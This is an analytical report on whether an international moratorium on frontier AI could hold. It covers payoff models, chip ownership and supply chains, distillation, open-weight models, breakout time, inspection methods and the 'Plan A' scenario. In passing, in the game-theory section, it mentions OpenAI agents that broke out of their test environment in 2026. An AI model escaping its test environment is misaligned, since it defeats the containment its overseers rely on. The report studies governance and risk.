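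Roussel and colleagues believe governments' fear of catastrophe is growing. They cite opinion polls, the safety institutes several governments have founded, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures. These are signs of worry, but nobody has measured any government's C, and a government can found a safety institute while racing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

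### An illustration with two equal rivals

A simplified example, with invented numbers apart from the 15%, shows how much the incentive to break a moratorium depends on C, the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe. States A and B are equally capable. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Each racing programme carries an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that races alone always wins. If both pause, each gets 0.5, as if it had an even chance of winning safely later. The table gives A's average payoff.

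| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| A races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C |

In the last entry, both states race. The chance that neither programme causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and A wins in half of those cases. In the other 28%, both states lose C.

If B pauses, A does better by racing when 0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, that is, when C is below about 2.3. If B races, A does better by pausing when −0.15C > 0.36 − 0.28C, that is, when C is above about 2.8. So a state always races if its C is below about 2.3 and always pauses if its C is above about 2.8. Between those values, each state does what it expects the other to do.

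Within that middle band, the more a state fears catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will also pause. When C is 2.4, it should pause only if it is at least 85% sure. The threshold falls to 63% at 2.5 and 24% at 2.7.

A higher risk lowers the band without changing its width. If each programme carried a 5% risk, the band would run from 9 to 9.5, and at 30% it would run from about 0.7 to 1.2. A government that thinks a catastrophe unlikely will therefore hold back only if it regards one as extremely bad.

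### What one reckless rival changes

Suppose A's leaders are reckless and their C is only 1. They race whatever B does. B's reply depends on its own C:

| B's C | B's payoff if it pauses | B's payoff if it races | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.19 | Races, and would have raced anyway |
| 2.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Races, but would have paused if A had |
| 5 | −0.75 | −1.03 | Pauses |

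A's recklessness makes B break the pact only when B's C is in the middle band, as in the middle row. With a C of 2, B would have broken the pact even if A had been trustworthy. With a C of 5, B keeps to it, because joining the race would raise the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 28%, and that matters more to B than an even chance of the prize. But the moratorium may still fail, because A can build the forbidden system while B holds back.

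This result depends on how much risk the second programme adds. If it raised the total risk only from 15% to 20%, B would pause against a racer only if C were above 8. The middle band would then run from 2.3 to 8, and one bad actor could cause many more pacts to collapse. If the second programme added no risk, the band would have no upper limit, as in the forum post and the RAND model.

Which is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building another, only the winner's mistakes would matter, but if a system could escape and do terrible damage before anyone had won, every programme would add to the danger. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in 2026 had not won any race, which gives some support to the second possibility. But developers who use the same flawed methods will tend to fail in the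 same way, so two programmes are probably less than twice as dangerous as one. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that when the loser's carelessness also matters, racing states may neglect safety even more, because it becomes a public good.

The example also assumes that a pause is worth the same to both states. A state in second place might expect a pause to keep it there, and so value the pause at 0.2 instead of 0.5. It would then race against a rival that paused unless its C was above 4.3. With a C of 3.5, it would break a pact that the leader was keeping, but would pause if the leader raced. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest, in *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, that one side can offer concessions to make an agreement worth more to a reluctant partner.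 They are discussing a reluctant leader, but concessions could also work for a state that is behind.

### Is winning decisive?

All these thresholds depend on how much better it is to win than to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning a race to AGI would allow the winner to dominate the losers completely. Without such dominance, the losers could eventually catch up, and coming second would be much less frightening. Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive advantage would require both a sudden leap in military power and a way to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the advantage grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up.

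Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report two more reasons for doubt in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other analysts think spies would soon steal whatever gave the winner its lead. Rendall and colleagues do not claim to know the answer. They compare humans speculating about what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

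In the illustration, if a safe loss were worth 0.5 instead of 0 (and a mutual pause therefore 0.75), the middle band would fall from 2.3–2.8 to about 0.7–0.9. Many more states would then keep the pact whatever their rivals did, but only if they believed a safe loss was worth that much. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who takes that literally will act as though losing were worth nothing.

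Breaking a pact also does not guarantee that the defector wins. Aarne and Petrie model a state that cheats in secret until the other side discovers it and starts racing too. They value the pact at 1 and treat losing the race and catastrophe alike as 0. Cheating then pays if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the cheat wins) > 1.

If a state values keeping the moratorium at 1, winning at 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe at 0, then with a 10% risk of catastrophe it needs at least a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If winning is worth 2, it needs only 56%. If the cheating were discovered quickly, the two sides would be nearly level, and the cheat's chance of winning would be not far above 50%. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than die in a catastrophe. Allowing for this makes cheating more tempting,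 because a failed attempt is less bad.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American government that races because it expects China to race may cause the race it fears.

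### Companies and states

Companies in one country face the same temptations, but their government can change the payoffs. In the illustration, if two companies have a C of 1, each gains 0.20 by racing when the other pauses and about 0.23 when the other races. A penalty worth a quarter of the prize would make pausing the best choice in both cases if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught half, the penalty would have to be about half the prize. Olson thought large groups needed this kind of coercion. According to the forum post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, so some company heads may welcome a rule that binds their rivals as well.

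A company may also care less than a state about some catastrophes. If an accident does damage worth a hundred times what the company owns, its shareholders lose only their investment and other people bear the rest. C can therefore be low even if nobody is wicked or foolish. Strict liability law or compulsory insurance could raise it, but only up to a point.

States have no regulator above them, and Katzke and Futerman think that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. A state that breaks a public promise to hold back will lose some credibility, but that loss is small compared with a decisive military advantage. Inspections let each side see what the other is doing, but they don't change the payoffs. They can therefore sustain a pact in a trust game, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma needs another reason to comply, such as the threat that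 others will resume development.

A moratorium between states also depends on each government's power over its own companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that firms follow national priorities. If a government signs but fails to enforce the rules at home, its partners may see a company's defection as the state's own.

### What two-player models leave out

The AI race involves more than two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would shrink the range in which a moratorium is stable, and this happens in the illustration. With three equal rivals, a mutual pause is worth only a third of the prize to each, so a state needs a C above 3.4, instead of 2.3 with two rivals, before it will pause when the others do. With five, it needs a C above 4.3.

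Governments also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability p while the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose that if AGI does arrive, racing alone is worth 1 more than holding back. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, restraint is stable only if it earns at least (1 − p)/p more per round than racing alone before AGI arrives. The required margin is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5, so a pact that held while AGI seemed distant could break down as AGI came closer. Restraint might not earn more at all unless rushed products caused costly accidents.

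A state's decision also depends on individual leaders, who may not choose what is rational for the country. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. A leader may also have private reasons to hurry. One commenter on the forum post observed that superintelligence might cure ageing, so building it quickly could allow a particular decision-maker to live almost indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such people may see no reason to race towards it, but they will also underestimate the danger of building it.

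In most of the models, all the players have the same beliefs about the danger. In reality, a government has to guess its rival's C. The rival's statements are weak evidence, because a government with a low C gains if others stop and so has good reason to sound alarmed.

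## Who has the means to build frontier AI alone?

Estimates of who could keep building frontier AI alone are more reliable than estimates of who would want to, because governments can hide how much they fear a catastrophe more easily than how many AI chips their companies own. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few large firms whose accounts and data centres outsiders can study.

### Who has the chips

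The research group Epoch AI counts the leading AI chips sold in recent years and works out who bought them. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, which puts the total near 20 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million, and their share had been shrinking. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

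Companies that train frontier models often rent their compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading American developers together used about 6 million H100e in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The other two-thirds of the world's compute was used for other purposes, so a government willing to commandeer its cloud companies could give a frontier project far more compute than any developer has now.

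### What a training run takes

The Berkeley statistician William Fithian said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months. Renting 100,000 chips for five months would cost about $1.1 billion, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

Astra's training run would come to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations even if its chips were no better than H100s. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 of them a little over three months. Renting them for that long would cost about $200 million.

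The next table shows these totals divided by Epoch's estimates of compute, on the unrealistic assumption that each actor uses all its chips for one run. The last row is for a hypothetical group with 1,000 chips.

| Actor | H100e, end of 2025 | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.7 days | 17 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.8 days | 18 days |
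| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| All Chinese companies | about 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4.7 days | 47 days |
| A small group | 1,000 | 8 years | 79 years |

In practice, no developer could do this, because its chips are spread over many sites and most are busy. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Epoch's Josh You said that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and that tying up about half of OpenAI's stock for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A final run is also only part of the work. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Still, the table shows that a shortage of chips would stop the small group but would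 not by itself stop China from training a model on the scale of today's best.

### Where new chips come from

An actor that broke a moratorium could start with the chips it had, but it would need new ones to keep growing, and no country makes the most advanced AI chips entirely by itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes the bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the very fast kind that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A secret factory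 for frontier chips is therefore not feasible today.

The United States depends on this chain too. American companies design most of the chips, but Taiwan makes them. If the United States broke a pact against the wishes of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, it might lose its source of new chips, though it would keep by far the largest existing stock. The United States also has a good deal of influence over all three. The Dutch and American governments have blocked China from buying ASML's best machines since 2019, and American rules have also barred it from buying high-bandwidth memory since December 2024.

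China has come closest to building its own supply chain. Fithian said that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025), the former State Department official Chris McGuire judged that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was probably stuck at an older generation of circuits. Its best chip at the time was two earlier processors packaged together, with specifications slightly below an H100's. Memory is a tighter limit. Asia Times reported that Huawei has announced its own memory chips, but according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI policy, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. American output of AI computing power is about 50 times China's.

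So China rents computing power abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding their training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there, full of Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, most of it through channels like this one. If the Chinese government broke a pact, it could lose the rented compute within days.

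### How far China depends on American work

Chinese developers also learn from American models, mainly through distillation. A developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

According to a December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The first figure comes from Epoch, which compares the release dates of Chinese and American models of similar ability. The second rests on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including rented chips. Based on how capabilities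 have grown with compute in the past, IFP expected this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the scarce evidence on distillation, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, to estimate that copying closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the four doublings in a 16-fold compute advantage are worth a little over three months each, and recovering 6.5 months is like having four times as many chips. The result is sensitive to the ratio. If American labs had only 8 times as much compute, the same method would give an unaided lead of under 10 months.

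The two figures fit together well, but ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American labs keep their best models in-house for a while. If so, either copying recovers less than 6.5 months or the unaided gap is more than 13. ChinaTalk leans towards the second, because Chinese labs also gain from being behind in other ways, such as buying older training data cheaply and hearing which methods worked. A rival explanation is that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason why labs with less compute should discover efficient methods faster than labs that can run more experiments.

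American companies have begun to restrict distillation of their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even a complete cut-off would slow China but not stop it, leaving it about a year behind. The same cut-off would happen under a moratorium that China refused to join, because American labs would have no new models for it to copy.

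### Other states, companies and small groups

No other country has nearly as many chips as the United States or China. If five American companies hold over 70% and Chinese ones 5%, everyone else shares less than a quarter, and that remainder includes several more American firms. Yet wealthy states can get close to the frontier. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Bellamy is judging his own institute's work, and such a project presumably benefits from the leaders' discoveries, as the Chinese ones do.

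Middle powers could also pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that they build frontier AI together, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as models. Such a consortium would still need chips from the same few suppliers, so it could hardly defy the United States and China if both were enforcing a halt, though it might succeed if one of them protected it.

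Large companies have the chips and the staff to build frontier AI, but others can take away their access to computing power. A cloud provider can cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, and a government can cut off the cloud provider. Google is the most self-sufficient, with chips of its own design equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, but its data centres are still subject to American law. A single company could therefore wreck a voluntary pact among companies, but it would threaten a pact among governments mainly if its own government chose not to stop it.

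A small group cannot train a frontier model today, though it can already download a powerful one. It might try to train its own by joining scattered chips over the internet, a method called distributed training. Leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this method. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters if the method improves.

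### Models that nobody can recall

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, 177 days, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Other estimates are somewhat higher:

| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
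| Raschka, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI bases its estimate on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is based on how long a task a model can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British estimate and adds that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. All of these estimates may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*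 reports that a British institute tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found its hacking ability far behind that of the frontier models.

A moratorium could stop further releases of model weights but could not undo earlier ones. The weights of a leading open model take up a terabyte or two, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and thousands of people may have copies. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, even for a single developer that wants to comply. Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it, though Kimi K3 still needs at least eight of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips.

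A defector that started with a good open-weight model could skip the first and usually largest stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text, and might still improve the model a great deal. According to Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. For comparison, the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points on Epoch's similar index. The defector would need well-designed practice tasks, skilled staff and a fair number of chips, since reinforcement learning can also take a lot of computing power. It would also lack the recipe for the original training data, which none of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's report disclosed.

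A defector can also improve a model's performance without further training, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this lets models trained on less than 10²⁵ operations perform at a frontier level on some tasks, and that a limit on training alone therefore misses part of the danger. But the extra reasoning also requires chips. Barnett points out that if it requires enough of them, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

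### How fast the threshold is falling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Measuring the trend is difficult because tests go out of date as models master them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting many tests and models on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Barnett gives a range of estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

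If the gain is g-fold a year, a model that takes C operations today comes within reach of an actor able to perform c operations after

t = ln(C/c) / ln(g) years.

The group with 1,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in six months, for some $13 million in rent at the price assumed above. It would have to wait this long:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today | Wait for a model that takes 10²⁷ today |
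|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 15 months |

If a moratorium allowed clusters of 1,000 chips, less than three years would pass before a small group could train a model well beyond most of the 2026 Claudes, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. This assumes that the group knows the new methods and that those methods work as well on small runs as on large ones, so the real wait is probably longer.

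A halt would slow these gains, though nobody knows by how much. Past estimates come from years when developers' compute was growing very fast (OpenAI's grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025), and developers used much of it for experiments that produce better methods. Without large experiments and the profits that pay for them, progress should be slower, but it would continue because researchers could still test ideas at small scale and publish them. Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well, and suggests regular interviews with the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier. Interviews would work much less well if the AI models still in use could do the research themselves.

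### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would use bottlenecks in chip-making to remove the means to break a moratorium. Factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training requires. Some could have an approved model's weights built into their circuits. People could keep using AI while governments replaced the old chips with the new ones. Until the old chips were retired, inspectors would have to register nearly all of them and check that nobody was using them for training.

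Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If training became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Ten H100s could then train a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today in seven weeks. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year instead, the same model would still take 1,000 H100s about 16 months. A ten-year pause is therefore believable only if the halt, or limits on research, slowed efficiency gains to a small fraction of their recent pace.

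Barnett's general warning about inference also applies to the permitted chips. If a model already in use when the pause began could automate AI research, those chips might help produce efficiency gains that undermine the pause. Under the proposal, the chips could be set to run only approved models, but whoever approves the models would then have to rule out any that could automate AI research.

The English version of the article, which Mint published, concedes other weaknesses in the plan. The pause might fail if the count of existing chips missed too many, or if leaders lost patience. Developers of the approved models could also become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Bellamy made a similar complaint about freezes in general, that whoever has the strongest model when the freeze begins will dominate the market.

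The ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian thinks that if one of them refused and openly kept expanding its AI industry, the suppliers' governments could slow it a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than negotiating one with it.

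## Would a secret project be found before it succeeded?

If the United States and China signed a moratorium, either of them could still start a covert project. To succeed, the project would have to finish before the other parties found and stopped it. Nuclear negotiators have dealt with the same problem for decades. They measure it by breakout time, the time a defector needs to get from what the rules permit to what they forbid.

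### The Iran deal

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany that aimed to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one nuclear weapon, to at least a year. American officials estimated it at two to three months before the deal. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up about 98% of its enriched stock. It kept the ability to make a bomb, but the other governments would have a year to notice an attempt and respond.

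The time the others have to detect a breach and act, before the defector's advantage becomes permanent, is the response window. If it closes when the defector finishes, a pact withstands a secret breach only if

breakout time > time to detect the breach + time to stop it.

If inspectors need six months to discover a project and governments need three more to stop it, the breakout time must be longer than nine months for them to stop it before it succeeds.

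The Iran deal collapsed for a different reason. The United States openly left it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. A long breakout time provides warning of a breach, but it does not motivate countries to stay in the pact.

### A breakout time for AI

A proposal posted online shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026 would set the limit on AI in the same way. The parties would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, and choose a limit that made this take at least two to three years. A model would count as dangerous if it could do all of AI research by itself or help someone carry out a biological attack. The author asks for a margin this long because the estimate could easily be wrong. An estimated three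 years might turn out to be one, and governments may need a year to react.

AI differs from uranium in two ways that make such a margin harder to secure. The first is that a better AI model helps its developers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half quicker to enrich. Suppose the path to a dangerous system has five stages, and each takes half as long as the one before because the models do more of the work. If the first stage takes 32 months, the others take 16, 8, 4 and 2. A halt after the fourth stage would leave a breakout time of two months, and a halt after the third would leave six. To have more than two years, the parties would need to halt after the first stage.

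The other difference is that the materials already exist. Iran had no bomb in 2015, whereas companies already own millions of AI chips and have trained models that can help with research. The proposal's author thinks AI able to do all of AI research is only one to two years away at the current pace, and therefore proposes deleting the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. But nobody can recall the open-weight models, which the author considers six to eight months behind. If all the better models were deleted, a developer starting from the open-weight ones and working at the industry's current pace would need 18 to 32 months to reach that level. Limits on chips could lengthen that time by slowing the developer down.

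### What inspectors would check

Most inspection plans concentrate on chips, including the one in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the work into preventing misuse of chips in monitored buildings, ensuring that new chips go to such buildings, and finding undeclared chips. It considers the first two tasks feasible. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a building, and governments could stop production at the few factories that make the chips. Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of the work and matters most for detecting a covert project.

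Chip sales records are a good place to start looking for a secret project. Using public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It also identified data centres that hold about 15% of the total, though it looked only for the largest ones. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. Governments could trace more chips than Epoch did by requiring manufacturers to open their customer files.

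Inspectors could then check whether the chips were at their recorded locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares visits, video inspections and a newer technique that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, including the trip both ways, is at most about 1,000 km away. Governments could test these methods on export controls before relying on them for a treaty.

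Large data centres also use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. About 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above that. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed smaller ones. Power use can only narrow the search, since some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw just as much. Inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state was trying hard to hide it, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

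Inspectors would also visit the declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that these visits could begin now, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with cameras, satellite images and accounts of nuclear material. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest proposed checks, which look for active deception, are not yet practical.

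A frontier project also needs people, and some of them may talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends interviews with researchers, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, and financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals. Even if each person is unlikely to reveal a project, the chance that someone will grows with the number of people who know about it. If 1,000 people know, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it each year, the chance that at least one will do so in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 100 people, it is about 10%. The chance per person is probably lower in a state that punishes informants harshly.

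Several studies conclude that governments could make such a system work if they prepared for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with good preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly if they later decide to. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable methods for some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. A moratorium on frontier training would mostly avoid that problem, because such training takes place in large data centres.

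### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how the United States and China might inspect each other. *AI 2040* recommends a deal it calls Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is milder than a full moratorium because the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as good as the best human experts. The group also wants companies to publish nearly all their research so that outsiders can judge whether it is safe.

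The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The group expects this process to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could.

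Nobody has attempted a search of this kind, so the 98.5% is a forecast. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, supports it by arguing that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. But public records have linked only 78% of chips to an owner, so much depends on what governments could add. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the necessary inspection systems do not yet exist. Alexander says they would take one to two years to develop. Friedman also disputes supporters' description of the deal as "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment.

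The group also estimated how much compute a well-run Chinese covert project could obtain if it began a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100e before allowing for the chance of discovery. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e, a third of that median, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

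### Could a year's work take a decade?

One reader was baffled by the scenario's timetable and asked why the covert project should need more than ten years to do one year of work. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2031 without a deal, and the deal takes full effect in early 2030, about a year earlier. Yet the covert project needs until 2043 to build AI better than the top human experts and until about 2044 to build superintelligence, even though it can read everyone else's published research.

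A member of the team replied that compute drives much of the progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The project's 500,000 H100e are 1/400 of the world total. A single leading developer has only part of that total, so the group elsewhere estimates that the project has about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. At that ratio, one year of a leading company's research would take the project 30 years if research speed were proportional to compute, or about five and a half years if it grew with the square root of compute. A delay of more than ten years is therefore possible, but it depends on how much of the work needs large numbers of chips.

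Whether a secret project would be found before it succeeded also depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The earlier formula for a small group's wait, ln(C/c)/ln(g), also gives the time that different amounts of hidden compute would need to match what all the world's AI chips could do when the pause began.

| Hidden share of world compute | Sixfold gain a year | Threefold | Twofold |
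|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (500,000 H100e of 200 million) | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 8.6 years |
| 0.75% (1.5 million of 200 million) | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 1.5% (all the chips Plan A fails to locate) | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 6.1 years |

A covert project would not need to match the whole world's compute. Starting from a 30-fold disadvantage, it would match a single leading company after 1.9 years if its gains were sixfold a year, or 4.9 years if they were twofold. It would then still have research to do, although it could have done some of it while catching up.

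A project with 1/400 of the compute would need more than ten years to catch up with the world total only if efficiency grew less than about 1.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that it grew sixfold a year in recent years. Plan A tries to slow these gains by having companies improve their models mainly with more chips. Chips are easier to guard than ideas, and a company that has to publish its discoveries has less reason to look for them. But any discoveries it publishes will also reach the covert project. A member of the team estimates that a covert project could use about 38% of all progress if companies published everything, 24% if only selected auditors saw the research, and 7% under strict secrecy.

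Critics worry about a sudden discovery as well as steady gains. Some think researchers will probably find a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make counting chips much less useful. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a team member replies that big leaps using so little compute have been rare. For example, people have long tried to copy the brain's methods without success. This record suggests that such a leap is unlikely in any one year, but the chance of one grows over a long pause.

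Another critic thinks the covert project might run out of working chips. AI chips in heavy use may last only about five years, and a state whose suppliers were under inspection would struggle to replace them. If so, a project that needs ten years is much less likely to succeed than one that needs three.

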